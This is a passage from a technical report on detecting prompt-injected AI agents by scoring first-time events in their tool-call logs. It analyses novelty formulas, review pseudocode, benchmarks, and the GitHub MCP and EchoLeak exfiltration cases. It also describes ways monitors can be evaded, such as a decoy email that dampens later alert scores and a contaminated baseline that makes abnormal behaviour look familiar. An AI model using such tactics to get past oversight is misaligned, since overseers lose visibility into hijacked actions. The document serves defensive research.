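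*From Noise to Signal* (2026), a paper on security logs, notes that statistical baselines may lose sensitivity when abnormal behaviour persists. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, showed part of this effect by simulating an agent with six tools. The agent behaved normally for 50 steps. Over the next 250 steps, low-risk tools fell from 75% to 15% of its calls, and medium-risk tools rose from 20% to 75%. One detector compared the agent's recent tool use with its growing history. Its score rose to 0.388 at step 261, then fell to 0.270 by the end as the changed behaviour filled the history. A second detector compared the agent with a frozen record of the first 50 steps, and its score was still rising at the end.

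The simulation doesn't show that the frozen record detects more. The frozen record's final score was 0.217, lower than the other detector's, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the frozen record's also includes risk ratings and how far the agent delegates work. Fernandez expects the other detector's score to approach zero in a long enough run, but the published 1,000-step results cover only the frozen record. All six tools had appeared in the first 50 steps, so a check for first-time tools would have raised no alert. Contamination is faster with first-time events than in this simulation, because a single admitted event makes its category familiar.

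One remedy is to have someone review the history before alerts begin. Reviewing the 413 categories instead of all 20,000 calls would take about seven hours, at a minute per category. The reviewer would spot the board minutes in that list but miss a supplier's folder that the agent opened because of an injection. For a coding agent with thousands of commands and files, the review would take far longer and the reviewer would understand fewer of the entries.

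The monitor can also wait, for example a week, before adding a new event to the history. If the security team discovers an attack in that time, it can discard everything from the affected run. The delay has to be longer than discovery usually takes, and Microsoft Entra's results alone can take 48 hours to appear. A legitimate new data source will keep counting as new all week, so the monitor has to group the repeats into one alert. An attack that nobody discovers within the week still enters the history.

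A frozen copy of the reviewed history protects against gradual change, but it becomes outdated. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. AWS recommends weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or longer windows for stable agents. CloudWatch lets the operator choose how fast its model adapts, but AWS cautions that the faster setting is more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal.

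A company could use the current history for daily alerts and the frozen copy for a quarterly check. In that check, an analyst would list every category added to the current history since the copy was made. Expense claims and salary records would appear together in this list, where the pattern is easier to see than in separate alerts. Most of the list would be new suppliers' folders, so merging those into one line would help.

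### Looking up and updating

The monitor has to look up an event before storing it, or every event would have itself as a precedent. Elastic's rules avoid this by excluding the period they are currently checking from the history. Similarly, a sample query from Microsoft collects the countries each user signed in from between 14 days ago and one hour ago, then looks for new countries in the last hour.

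In both designs the log itself is the history, so an event soon becomes a precedent even if no analyst has reviewed the alert. The illustrative pseudocode below keeps a separate list of accepted categories and adds an event that triggered an alert only after review. `score` calculates the novelty score.

```
process(event, now):
    c = category(event)
    new = []                            # scopes without a precedent
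    for s in scopes(event):             # this copy, all copies, this clerk
        if (s, c) in accepted and now - accepted[s, c] <= window(c):
            accepted[s, c] = now        # update the date of last use
        else:
            add s to new
    if new is empty:
        return "familiar"

    change = registered_change(event, c, now)
    if change exists:
        if change.lasting:
            for s in new: accepted[s, c] = now
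        return "expected"

    learning = in_learning_period(event.agent, now)
    alert = (not learning) and score(event, new) >= threshold
    for s in new:
        add event to pending[s, c]      # create the entry if necessary
        if learning or alert:
            pending[s, c].needs_review = true
    if alert:
        send event to analysts          # join any open alert on c
    return "first-time"

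review(s, c, verdict):
    events = remove pending[s, c]
    if verdict == "safe":
        accepted[s, c] = time of latest event in events
    if verdict == "attack":
        remove all pending events from the same runs
    # "one-off": nothing enters, so the next occurrence is new again

every day:
    for each (s, c) in pending:
        if not needs_review and first event is older than delay:
            accepted[s, c] = time of latest event
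            remove pending[s, c]
```

A reviewer checks every event from the learning period, and every event that raised an alert, before it enters the history. First-time events with low scores enter automatically after the delay, because there are too many to review. If an alert later in the same run turns out to be an attack, the monitor also discards any of those first-time events that are still waiting.

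The "one-off" verdict is for harmless events that shouldn't become familiar, such as the clerk's request for the office holiday calendar. Microsoft Entra offers analysts a similar choice for agents. According to Microsoft, "Confirm safe" tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, while "Dismiss risk" can close a harmless case without stopping the system from flagging similar activity.

Suppose an injected email makes the Lyon copy query the personnel database at 10:02 and again at 10:05. The first query raises an alert and is held as pending. The second still counts as new because the first is not yet in the history, so it joins the same alert. If an analyst marks the case as an attack the next day, neither query enters the history, and another injected query a week later raises a new alert. If the monitor had added the first query to the history immediately, it would have treated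 all the later ones as familiar.

If events are added to the history only after review, the delay depends on how quickly the analysts work. If they take a week to review an alert about a supplier's new web portal, the portal still counts as new all that week. If each alert also stops the agent, the supplier gets no confirmations until someone has reviewed the case.

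## Turning a first occurrence into a score

The simplest novelty score is 1 if an event's category is missing from the history and 0 otherwise. It ignores how often the agent does new things of that kind. In three months the invoice agent has used only 8 different API operations, but it has opened 400 different data sources, an average of more than four new ones a day. A ninth operation would be remarkable, while a 401st data source is probably another supplier. Both would score 1, so an analyst with time for one alert a day couldn't tell from the score which to open.

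### The chance of a new value

A better score is high when a new value was unlikely. That requires an estimate of the probability that the next observation will have a value that isn't in the history. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *Learning Rules for Anomaly Detection of Hostile Network Traffic*, describe a network intrusion detector called LERAD, which uses the estimate

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{r}{n},$$

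where $n$ is the number of observations and $r$ is the number of distinct values among them. Each of the $r$ values was new exactly once, so $r$ of the $n$ observations were first occurrences. If new values keep appearing at that rate, the next observation is new with probability $r/n$. Tandon and Chan, in *Detecting Anomalies by Learning Weighted Rules*, credit the formula to Witten and Bell, who worked on data compression. A compression program has to reserve some probability for symbols that haven't occurred in the text so far, which is much the same problem.

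For the invoice agent, $r/n$ is 8/20,000 = 0.04% for API operations and 400/20,000 = 2% for data sources. By this estimate, a new operation is 50 times less likely than a new data source.

The formula is easy to compute, but its estimates tend to be too high. Mahoney and Chan (2001) point out in their paper on *PHAD*, an earlier detector, that most new values probably occur early in the training period. The invoice agent must have opened many of its 400 sources in the first weeks, when everything was new, but $r/n$ averages those first uses over all three months.

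The Good–Turing estimate avoids this by counting only the values that have occurred exactly once. Suppose we remove one call from the history and check whether its data source would be new to the remaining calls. It would be new only if no other call opened that source. The share of calls that pass this check is therefore the share that would have been new, given all the others:

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n},$$

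where $N_1$ is the number of values that have occurred once.

*Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, states the identity behind the estimate. If value $y$ has probability $p_y$ and the observations are independent, the chance that $y$ is absent from $n$ observations and then occurs in the next one is $p_y(1-p_y)^n$. Adding this up over all values gives the expected chance of a new value. The chance that $y$ occurs exactly once in $n+1$ observations is $(n+1)\,p_y(1-p_y)^n$, because the single occurrence can be in any of $n+1$ positions. So

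$$\frac{E[N_1 \text{ in } n+1 \text{ observations}]}{n+1} = \sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^n .$$

If 120 of the invoice agent's data sources have occurred exactly once, the estimate is 120/20,000 = 0.6%, less than a third of the 2% from $r/n$. At 220 calls a day, that means one or two new sources a day rather than four or five.

The estimate for API operations may be zero, because the agent may well have used all 8 of them more than once. But a new tool or an injection could still produce a ninth operation, and a score that divides by the estimate would be infinite. The monitor could instead treat one operation as if it had occurred once, which gives 1/20,000, or use $r/n$, which is never zero.

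Even 20,000 calls don't guarantee a precise estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a theorem for independent observations: with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the estimate is within

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

of the true value. With $n$ = 20,000 and $\gamma$ = 5%, the margin is about 3.6 percentage points, six times the estimate itself. The actual error will usually be much smaller, because the theorem has to hold for every possible distribution.

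Dependence between calls is a more serious problem. If the agent opens each new supplier's folder three times while handling that supplier's first invoice, hardly any folder will have a count of one, and the estimate will be near zero even though new folders appear every day. Mahoney and Chan (2003) warn in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data* that estimates from single occurrences are usually too low for network traffic because it comes in bursts. They divide by the number of distinct values rather than the number of observations, so their figures aren't comparable with the 0.6% here. Counting each data source at most once per run would remove much of this error.

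An operator can also use these counts to help decide when to end the learning period. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing to machine-learning systems in use and also includes values that have occurred too rarely to be reliable. The operator could wait until sources with fewer than, say, five calls account for only a small share of the agent's work.

### The time since the last new value

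PHAD and LERAD multiply the inverse of $r/n$ by a third quantity:

$$\text{score} = \frac{t\,n}{r},$$

where $t$ is the time since the last new value of the same kind. The score is the inverse of $(r/n) \times (1/t)$. The factor $r/n$ is the average rate of new values in training, and $1/t$ is a crude estimate of the current rate: if the last new value came 6,000 calls ago, new values are now occurring about once in 6,000 calls.

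The detectors need $t$ because they stop adding values to the history when training ends. If someone then installs a program that produces unfamiliar traffic, every packet from it counts as new and would get the same high score from $n/r$ alone. Multiplying by $t$ gives the first packet a high score and the following ones low scores.

Mahoney and Chan's analysis of the 1999 data gives a small example. The training sequence is *ababc*, so $n$ = 5 and $r$ = 3, and the test sequence is *aadad*. Only *d* does not appear in training. The first *d* comes three observations after *c*, the last new value in training, and scores 3 × 5/3 = 5. The second comes two observations after the first and scores 2 × 5/3 = 3.33.

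Suppose a software release makes the invoice agent use a new operation after 6,000 calls without one. That call scores 15,000,000, but if the agent repeats the operation ten calls later, the second call scores only 25,000. A monitor that merges repeated alerts, as in the pseudocode above, already handles repeats of a single operation. The factor $t$ also helps when a release introduces five different operations at once, because the last four get low scores even though each is new.

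This damping can hide an attack. If an injection makes the agent use a new operation one call after the release introduces its first, the injected call scores just 2,500. An attacker who knew this could send a harmless email that makes the agent do something new, then send the real injection. The monitor can reduce accidental masking by ignoring registered changes when it measures $t$, but that doesn't stop a deliberate decoy.

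Mahoney and Chan derive $tn/r$ from probabilities, but it is better to treat it as a ranking. Both $r/n$ and $1/t$ estimate how often new values occur, so multiplying them partly counts the same evidence twice. The invoice agent has used a new operation once every 2,500 calls on average, and the latest gap is 6,000 calls, which gives a score of 15,000,000. This doesn't mean that the event had a one in 15 million chance of happening.

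### The invoice agent's scores

For the invoice agent, it makes sense to measure $t$ in calls. PHAD uses seconds, but LERAD counts records so that gaps in the data don't affect the score. With seconds, an agent that was idle all weekend would get higher scores on Monday morning just because time had passed.

| First-time event | $n$ | $r$ | $t$ (calls) | Score $tn/r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New API operation | 20,000 | 8 | 6,000 | 15,000,000 |
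| New data source | 20,000 | 400 | 50 | 2,500 |
| New error type | 300 | 5 | 10,000 | 600,000 |

The ninth operation now scores 6,000 times as high as the 401st data source. A factor of 50 comes from $n/r$ and a factor of 120 from $t$.

For error types, $n$ is the number of errors rather than the number of calls. This follows PHAD, which counts only the packets that contain the field in question. If $n$ were all 20,000 calls, the new error type would score 40,000,000 and outrank the new operation. If the monitor measured $t$ in errors instead of calls, $t$ would fall from 10,000 to about 150 and the score to 9,000. The operator has to use one convention consistently and should be wary of small score differences between kinds of event.

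The table also shows that the attack used throughout this report would not stand out from a harmless new folder. The personnel database is a new data source, so the query scores 2,500, the same as a new supplier's folder would at that moment. The many harmless folders have made new data sources unremarkable.

Merging the supplier folders into one category can fix this. That leaves 11 data sources, and if the last new one appeared 6,000 calls ago, the personnel query scores 6,000 × 20,000/11, or about 10.9 million. LERAD can do something similar by learning conditional rules. For example, one rule is that if a request goes to port 80, the usual port for web traffic, its first word is GET. Each condition has its own $n$, $r$ and $t$, so variety in one kind of traffic doesn't lower the scores in another.

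If the database refuses the query, the new error type scores 600,000 as well. PHAD adds the scores of all the new fields in a packet, which here would give 602,500. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) has a formula for combining signals over a longer period.

### Logarithms

The scores differ so widely that they are hard to read or plot. Taking the logarithm to base 10 turns 2,500, 600,000 and 15,000,000 into 3.4, 5.8 and 7.2. Each extra point means the original score is ten times as high. The order of the events stays the same, so the logarithm on its own doesn't change which alerts an analyst sees first.

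PHAD adds scores before taking the logarithm, and the order matters. If the monitor instead added the logarithms of the scores for two new supplier folders, it would get 6.8, which is more than the 5.8 for a new error type, although the two folders' original scores add up to only 5,000. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the scores, so a run with several trivial novelties would easily outrank a run with one serious one.

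### Weighting by harm

A novelty score doesn't measure how much harm the new event could do. The invoice agent gets the same score for listing its own folders for the first time as for first creating a rule that forwards all mail to an outside address. The operator can correct this by giving each operation and data source a weight based on the worst harm it could plausibly cause, then multiplying the score by that weight. Reading an ordinary business document might have a weight of 1, while reading staff records, sending data outside the company or moving money might have a weight of 1,000.

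| First-time event | Score | Harm weight | Weighted score | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a new supplier's folder | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 3.4 |
| Opens the personnel database | 2,500 | 1,000 | 2,500,000 | 6.4 |
| Causes a new error about a date format | 600,000 | 1 | 600,000 | 5.8 |
| Lists its own folders | 15,000,000 | 1 | 15,000,000 | 7.2 |
| Creates a mail-forwarding rule | 15,000,000 | 1,000 | 15,000,000,000 | 10.2 |

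The personnel query now ranks well above the new supplier's folder but still below the harmless folder listing, so the weights don't fully make up for a poor choice of categories. They also can't raise the scores of familiar events, such as a payment with a changed account number, because the weight multiplies a novelty score of zero.

These weights are invented, and published tests of harm weighting for this kind of score are hard to find. $tn/r$ measures how unusual an event is, not how likely it is to be an attack, so the weighted score is not an expected loss, which would be the probability of an attack times the damage.

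The weights that Tandon and Chan tested instead express confidence in each rule. LERAD discards any rule that a harmless record breaks during a final check. Tandon and Chan keep the rule but halve its weight each time a record breaks it, and raise the weight slightly each time a record obeys it. On system-call logs from ordinary software, this raised their detection measure from 60% to 94% of the maximum, counting only false-positive rates up to 1%. Rules that LERAD would have discarded caught most of the newly detected attacks. In the invoice agent's case, a strict check would discard the rule about data sources because new suppliers keep breaking it, and the monitor would then miss the personnel query.

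### Setting the threshold

The operator still has to decide which score is high enough for an alert. An operator with a collection of past attacks could choose a threshold that catches most of them. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, set theirs to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. A company with a new agent has no such collection, but it has plenty of harmless calls.

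It can build the history from the first 18,000 calls and treat the last 2,000, about nine days' work, as if they were live. LERAD likewise reserves the last 10% of its training data for its final check. The invoice agent has used no new operation for 6,000 calls and had no new error type for 10,000, so all the first-time events in this period are new data sources. At the Good–Turing rate of 0.6%, there would be about 12 of them. If the highest score among them is 20,000, a threshold just above that would have caused no false alarms in those nine days. That threshold would catch a new operation or error type, but it would catch the personnel query, which scores 2,500, only with the harm weight.

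Nine days without a false alarm is limited evidence, because even if false alarms occurred independently at an average of one every three days, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. The held-out calls should also come after those in the history. If the operator drew them at random from the whole three months, nearly every data source in them would also be in the history, and the threshold would be too low.

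The threshold also needs regular updates, because scores rise even when nothing new happens. If the invoice agent makes another 20,000 calls without a new operation, $n$ is 40,000 and $t$ is 26,000, so the ninth operation would score 130 million instead of 15 million. LERAD avoids part of this increase by fixing $n$ and $r$ at the end of training, but $t$ continues to grow.

New tools are another reason to recalibrate. Abbasi and colleagues tested trained detectors on records of AI agents' tool calls and found that thresholds set during training failed when the test runs used unfamiliar tools. None of those detectors used $tn/r$, but a threshold for $tn/r$ would have the same weakness if the agent got ten new tools at once.

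### Results on network data

PHAD checks 33 fields in packet headers, the control information at the start of each unit of network traffic. Mahoney and Chan evaluated it on a 1999 data set of simulated traffic from an air force base's network, commissioned by the US defence research agency DARPA. They trained PHAD on seven days of traffic without attacks and tested it on nine later days. It detected 72 of 201 attack instances, with 10 false alarms a day.

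The factor $t$ appears to have been important. When Mahoney and Chan replaced $tn/r$ with a score that depended only on each value's average frequency in training, an otherwise similar version of PHAD detected 8 attacks instead of 64. After they removed repeated alarms about the same machine within a minute, the gap narrowed to 27 against 67. Removing repeats partly substitutes for $t$, because it stops a single burst of alarms from using up all the allowed false alarms.

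The developers could see the test data while they tuned PHAD, and they chose the threshold afterwards to allow 100 false alarms in total, neither of which an operator can do with future attacks. Mahoney and Chan were also suspicious of one field, the time-to-live value, which starts at a fixed number and drops by one at each router. About half of the detections depended on it, mostly because attack packets had the values 126 or 253, which never occurred in training. This was probably because the simulated attacks came from a machine one router further away than the other machines. Without this field, PHAD detected 54 attacks.

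Their later analysis found the problem throughout the data. They built a deliberately naive detector that raised an alarm whenever one particular byte of a connection request had a new value. Using one byte of the sender's address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, which would have been competitive with the best systems in the original evaluation. When they mixed in real traffic from a university server, it no longer detected any attacks.

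The simulation had too little variety. Its 50,650 connection requests came from 29 addresses, while 210,297 real requests came from 24,924. The score's $n/r$ term was about 1,750 in the simulation and 8 in the real traffic, so a new address looked about 200 times more surprising than it should have. Many of the attacks were on public services such as web servers, where new addresses are normal.

With real traffic mixed in, PHAD's detections fell from 76 to between 18 and 32, depending on which weeks the researchers used. (The 76 is higher than the earlier 72 because they had filtered the traffic and counted attacks differently.) LERAD's fell from 87 to about 30. Mahoney and Chan judged that 76% of PHAD's remaining detections had a plausible connection to the attack, up from 41%.

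Another test of LERAD used only real traffic from the same university server, and included only six kinds of attack, mostly worms and scans. Two versions of LERAD together detected three of the six on average, with each version raising 10 false alarms a day. This is probably the fairest result for $tn/r$ on a network, but six attacks are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

Mahoney (2002), in *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection Based on Packet Bytes*, criticised $tn/r$ for giving a zero to any value that has occurred before. He added a second term that is high for known values that are rare and haven't occurred for a long time. On the simulated data, $tn/r$ detected 104 of 185 attacks at 100 false alarms, and the improved score detected 132. When Mahoney and Chan later mixed in real traffic, the improved detector's total fell to 41, so the size of the gain is doubtful.

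The idea is still attractive for agents because it could catch some events that a contaminated history hides. If an injection made the invoice agent reopen the board minutes after two months, the added term would give that visit a high score, but it would also give a high score to the harmless yearly ledger export.

### Tests on AI agents

No one appears to have published a test of $tn/r$ on AI agents. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors, including TraceAegis and Agent-Sentry, that check records of agents' tool calls for signs of hijacking or abnormal behavior. The detectors use rules, neural networks and language models, and the review doesn't describe any as using $tn/r$. The researchers say their search wasn't systematic, so they may have missed some work.

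Their own experiments suggest that tests on agents can have the same flaw as the 1999 data. They trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent runs, and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool responses contain injected instructions. None of the detectors ranked hijacked runs above harmless ones more often than chance, though one had been almost perfect when trained and tested only on AgentDojo. They found that superficial features of each benchmark, such as fixed attack phrases, were enough to separate hijacked runs from harmless ones.

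A novelty score doesn't depend on the wording of an attack, but too little variety in the test environment would distort it. If a simulated office has a dozen contacts and three folders, anything an attacker asks for will probably be new, and $n/r$ will be unrealistically high. The AgentDojo runs that Abbasi and colleagues used are also too few and too mixed to serve as a history, since only 392 were harmless and those came from five language models doing four kinds of work. A proper test of $tn/r$ would need months of real calls from one agent, followed by injections that its operators had not used to tune the score.

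## Which prompt injections cause first-time events

The result of such a test depends on which injections the testers choose. If every injected email told the invoice agent to create a mail-forwarding rule, a novelty score would detect nearly all the attacks that worked, because the agent had never created one before. If every email told it to swap the account number in a payment, the score might detect none. A detection rate therefore means little unless we know what traces the attacks leave in the log.

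### Five kinds of trace

Sequeira and Iqbal distinguish injections that redirect the agent to an unrelated task, make it deviate partway through its own task, or add actions to that task. These categories don't determine whether an attack causes a first-time event, since an added action may be one the agent performs every day. The table below sorts attacks on the invoice agent by what a monitor must record for each attack to produce a first-time event.

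| Trace | Example | What the monitor has to record |
|---|---|---|
| New operation | The agent creates a mail-forwarding rule. | The operation |
| Familiar operation, new target | The agent queries the personnel database. | The operation with the data source or recipient's domain |
| Familiar operations, new combination | The agent reads one supplier's price list and emails it to another supplier. | Pairs of events in the same run |
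| Familiar action, altered content | The agent puts the attacker's account number into a payment to a known supplier. | Selected argument values, or the text itself |
| No tool call | The agent tells a clerk that a false invoice matches its order. | The agent's answers |

A new operation is the easiest of these to detect, because harmless new operations are rare for an agent with a narrow job. The monitor can detect the personnel query only if it also records which table the agent opened.

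To detect new combinations of familiar events, a monitor needs a record of which events have followed each other, because it would miss them if it looked up one event at a time. Sequeira and Iqbal give the example of an email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it. The agent may do both regularly, but deleting a message right after forwarding it could mean that an attacker is removing the evidence. The invoice agent's 8 operations can form only 64 ordered pairs, so 20,000 calls have probably included every pair that its normal work requires, and a new pair would be worth scoring.

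Pairs of targets are harder to monitor because every new supplier creates new pairs. For the price list, the monitor could record whether an email's recipient belongs to the supplier whose folder the agent has just opened. If every earlier recipient did, the first one who doesn't is a first-time event, and ordinary new suppliers don't cause one.

Whether an injection counts as a new target or only as altered content depends on the categories the monitor uses. If the monitor stores account numbers together with suppliers, the attacker's number is a new value for a known supplier, and a fairly informative one because companies seldom change banks. Free text has no such category, so an injection could make the agent confirm the wrong delivery address in a reply to a known supplier without causing a first-time event.

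Other defences also treat these traces separately. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reviews each tool call before it runs. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call pursues a goal the user didn't ask for, and whether the arguments match the user's request. The third check is meant for cases where an injection keeps the email tool but changes the recipient. Because the program compares the call with the user's request rather than the agent's history, it could flag a recipient the agent has emailed many times.

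An attack that adds no tool call gives a tool-call monitor nothing new to compare with past calls. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a hotel listing whose hidden text makes the agent recommend that hotel to every user. The agent searches for hotels as usual, and only its answer is wrong.

Sometimes the new event occurs below the level of the tool call, as in the altered bibliography skill that Bühler and colleagues tested. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded both the system calls and the agent's own transcript for 4,047 runs of a Claude agent. They covered 12 types of attack and found the two logs nearly complementary, because some types that were hard to detect from one log were easy to detect from the other. Their classifiers used counts, such as the number of files opened, and did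 not check for new names. The study therefore supports keeping both logs but gives no detection rate for first-time events.

### What AgentDojo's tasks require

AgentDojo, the benchmark that Abbasi and colleagues used, gives a rough idea of how many attacks need a new operation. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo with four simulated environments (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank), which have 74 tools in total. They wrote 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, then paired every user task with every injection task from the same environment, which gave 629 test cases. Each task comes with a list of the tool calls it requires, so we can compare the calls the user needs with those the attacker needs.

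In 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack. In the other 83%, the attacker needs at least one more tool. Often the user's task only reads data, such as emails, while the attacker's task must write something, such as a new email. The examples below come from the researchers' overview of the environments, and the last column is an inference from the wording of the tasks.

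| Environment | User task | Injected task | What the attack adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Count today's appointments | Send a security code to the attacker | New operations (reading and sending email) |
| Slack | Invite Dora, whose address is on her website | Send Alice a phishing link | Probably a new operation (sending a message) |
| Travel | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris | A new target |
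| Banking | Pay a bill | Send as much money as possible to the attacker | A new recipient, and perhaps a balance check |

The bank and hotel examples show that an attack can cause a first-time event even if it needs hardly any new tools. To detect it, the monitor would have to record who receives the money or which hotel the agent books. If the agent books a different hotel for each customer, though, a new hotel is very weak evidence of an attack.

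The 83% is also not a detection rate, because it compares each attack with a single user task, whereas a real agent's history contains months of different tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues chose the tools to suit the user tasks, so presumably almost every tool serves at least one task. If one agent had completed all 40 Workspace tasks, its history would include nearly all of that environment's 24 tools, and hardly any injection would cause a first-time event at the tool level. The same benchmark could therefore give a rate anywhere from near zero to 83%, depending on which tasks the testers put into the history.

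In an example from the Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes model results on AgentDojo, the user asks how long it is until lunch with a colleague, and the injection tells the agent to email all unread messages to an outsider and delete the sent email. For an agent that has only answered calendar questions, sending and deleting email are both new. If the agent also manages the user's inbox, both operations are familiar, and the monitor would have to detect the outside address or the combination of sending and deleting.

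The invoice agent has a much narrower job than an office assistant, so novelty scoring suits it better. But a careful operator would also give it few tools beyond those it needs. If the job never requires forwarding rules, for example, removing the permission to create them is better than waiting for an alert.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence that does this for each task. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model selects the tools that the user's task needs, and the agent can't use any others. An agent based on GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in roughly half of the test cases without a defence, and in 7.5% with this tool filter. In 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. If about half of those attacks had succeeded, and no others, the rate would have been 8.5%. That is close to the measured 7.5%, but the match may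 partly be luck, because success rates varied widely between environments (up to 92% in Slack). *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that a similar filter also stopped many attacks on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent.

These 2024 attack rates are out of date because developers have since replaced the models tested. In 2026, Ying and colleagues ran the same 629 cases against an undefended agent. The wording that had worked best in 2024 still succeeded 45% of the time, while six other wordings succeeded only 2% to 4% of the time. The 17% figure should stay accurate for longer because it describes the tasks rather than the models. But it applies only to the original test cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with over 900 combinations. The US AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy, adds attacks that steal data in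 bulk, and some of these might be easier to detect by volume than by novelty.

Debenedetti and colleagues also warn that an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until the user gives the agent a task that needs the same tools as the attack. This would defeat a filter that considers only the current task, but not a monitor that uses the agent's whole history, because an operation the agent has never performed stays new however long the agent waits.

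Some test sets would make novelty scoring look better than it is. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses DirectInject, which combines four kinds of harmless document task with 14 injected tool calls, all unrelated to those tasks. If the agent's history contained only the harmless tasks, almost every successful attack would be a first-time event. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows a case from AgentDojo in which the injected text overwrites the bill that the user wants the agent to pay. An agent that can't find the bill may search in unusual places or cause errors even if it ignores the injection, and a tester could mistake the resulting alert for a detected attack.

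### Tool names against content

AgentDojo's task lists show which tools an attack needs, but not how well a detector can recognise attacks from tool names. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, May 2026) tested something close to this. Its main data came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks and 34 tools, and included 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked agent runs.

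Zavrak trained classifiers on metadata and content. The metadata was the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments (a number computed from them that doesn't reveal what they were). The content was the text of the arguments and responses, which a language model had converted into lists of numbers that reflect the text's meaning.

The measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked run higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

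| Information | No task in both training and test data | Runs split at random |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

When no task appeared in both the training and test data, Zavrak's metadata classifier did only slightly better than chance, and its results varied a lot across three repeats (standard deviation 0.106). It appeared to be quite good when Zavrak split the runs at random, which put the same tasks in both sets. Different tasks use different tools, so the classifier could then learn which tools belonged to which task instead of learning to recognise attacks.

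The higher figure is probably not realistic for a new agent, because the random split gave the classifier attacked runs of the tasks on which Zavrak later tested it. The operator of a new agent knows its usual tasks but has only harmless runs.

The low metadata figure isn't a fair estimate of how well novelty scoring would work either. The classifiers learned from runs labelled as harmless or attacked, whereas a novelty score compares an agent with its own past. The metadata also didn't identify targets, and a hash can't show that the agent has contacted a new domain when the other arguments are ordinary. Finally, RAS-Eval's attacks mostly don't change which tools the agent calls, so the tools' names can't reveal much. In 81.9% of the attacked runs, the attack altered both the inputs and the outputs of tools, and in the rest it altered one or the other.

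The advantage of content may be exaggerated. Eight language models produced the harmless runs, but only one of them, GLM-4-Flash, produced the attacked runs, so a classifier could have partly learned that model's writing style. Zavrak found that metadata couldn't identify GLM-4-Flash, but had too few harmless runs from that model to do a comparable test for content.

Even with the content, altered arguments were hard to detect. In one repeat, the classifier caught 87% of the attacks that changed both inputs and outputs, but only 37% of the 57 that changed inputs alone. Zavrak suggests that swapping one file path or identifier for another may look like normal variation. A novelty monitor that stored those values, which the study didn't test, could do better on some of these attacks, because a path the agent has never opened is new even if it resembles the usual ones.

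### The GitHub MCP server case

Public reports of actual injections let us infer which events would have been new. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack on agents connected to GitHub, a website where developers store code in collections called repositories. The user had several private repositories and a public one, where anyone could post a bug report (an "issue"). The researchers posted an issue containing hidden instructions for the agent. When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, it read the planted one, collected information from the private repositories, and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. The information included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

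In the GitHub MCP attack, the tools worked as designed. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from the German technology site heise, explains that the server acts through the user's own account, so it can reach everything the user can. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* points out that this one server let the agent read private data, exposed it to text written by outsiders and gave it a way to send data out, so an attacker didn't need the agent to connect to anything else.

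The demonstration used test repositories, so there was no long history to compare it with. Two invented histories show how much the agent's usual job affects which events count as first-time.

| Event | Agent that only sorts public bug reports | Developer's everyday coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| It reads the issues in the public repository. | Familiar | Familiar |
| It reads files in the private repositories. | New target | Familiar |
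| It opens a pull request in the public repository. | New operation | Familiar |
| It does the last two in the same run. | New combination | New if the developer keeps private and public work apart |

For the agent that sorts bug reports, the attack is about as visible as an injection can be. The first alert would come when the agent reads a private repository, before any data has left, so a monitor that can pause the agent at that point can prevent the leak. For the everyday coding agent, only the combination of reading a private repository and publishing its data in a pull request might be new. The alert would then come with the pull request, and the monitor would have to hold the request until someone had reviewed it.

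Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the attack without any history of past runs, but it would also stop a developer who needs two repositories in the same session. A check based on which repositories the agent has used together before would let that developer work, but it couldn't block anything until it had recorded enough runs. It would also miss the attack if the developer often reads private code while working on the public project, because the combination would then be familiar.

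### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by the time they published it that June (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists Microsoft's severity rating of 9.3 out of 10 and no known exploitation.

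The attack began with an email containing hidden instructions. The user later asked Copilot a question about internal matters, and Copilot retrieved the email along with other material. Its answer included an image whose web address contained confidential data. Without the user clicking on anything, the user's program requested the image through a Microsoft domain, and a Microsoft service forwarded the request to the attacker's server.

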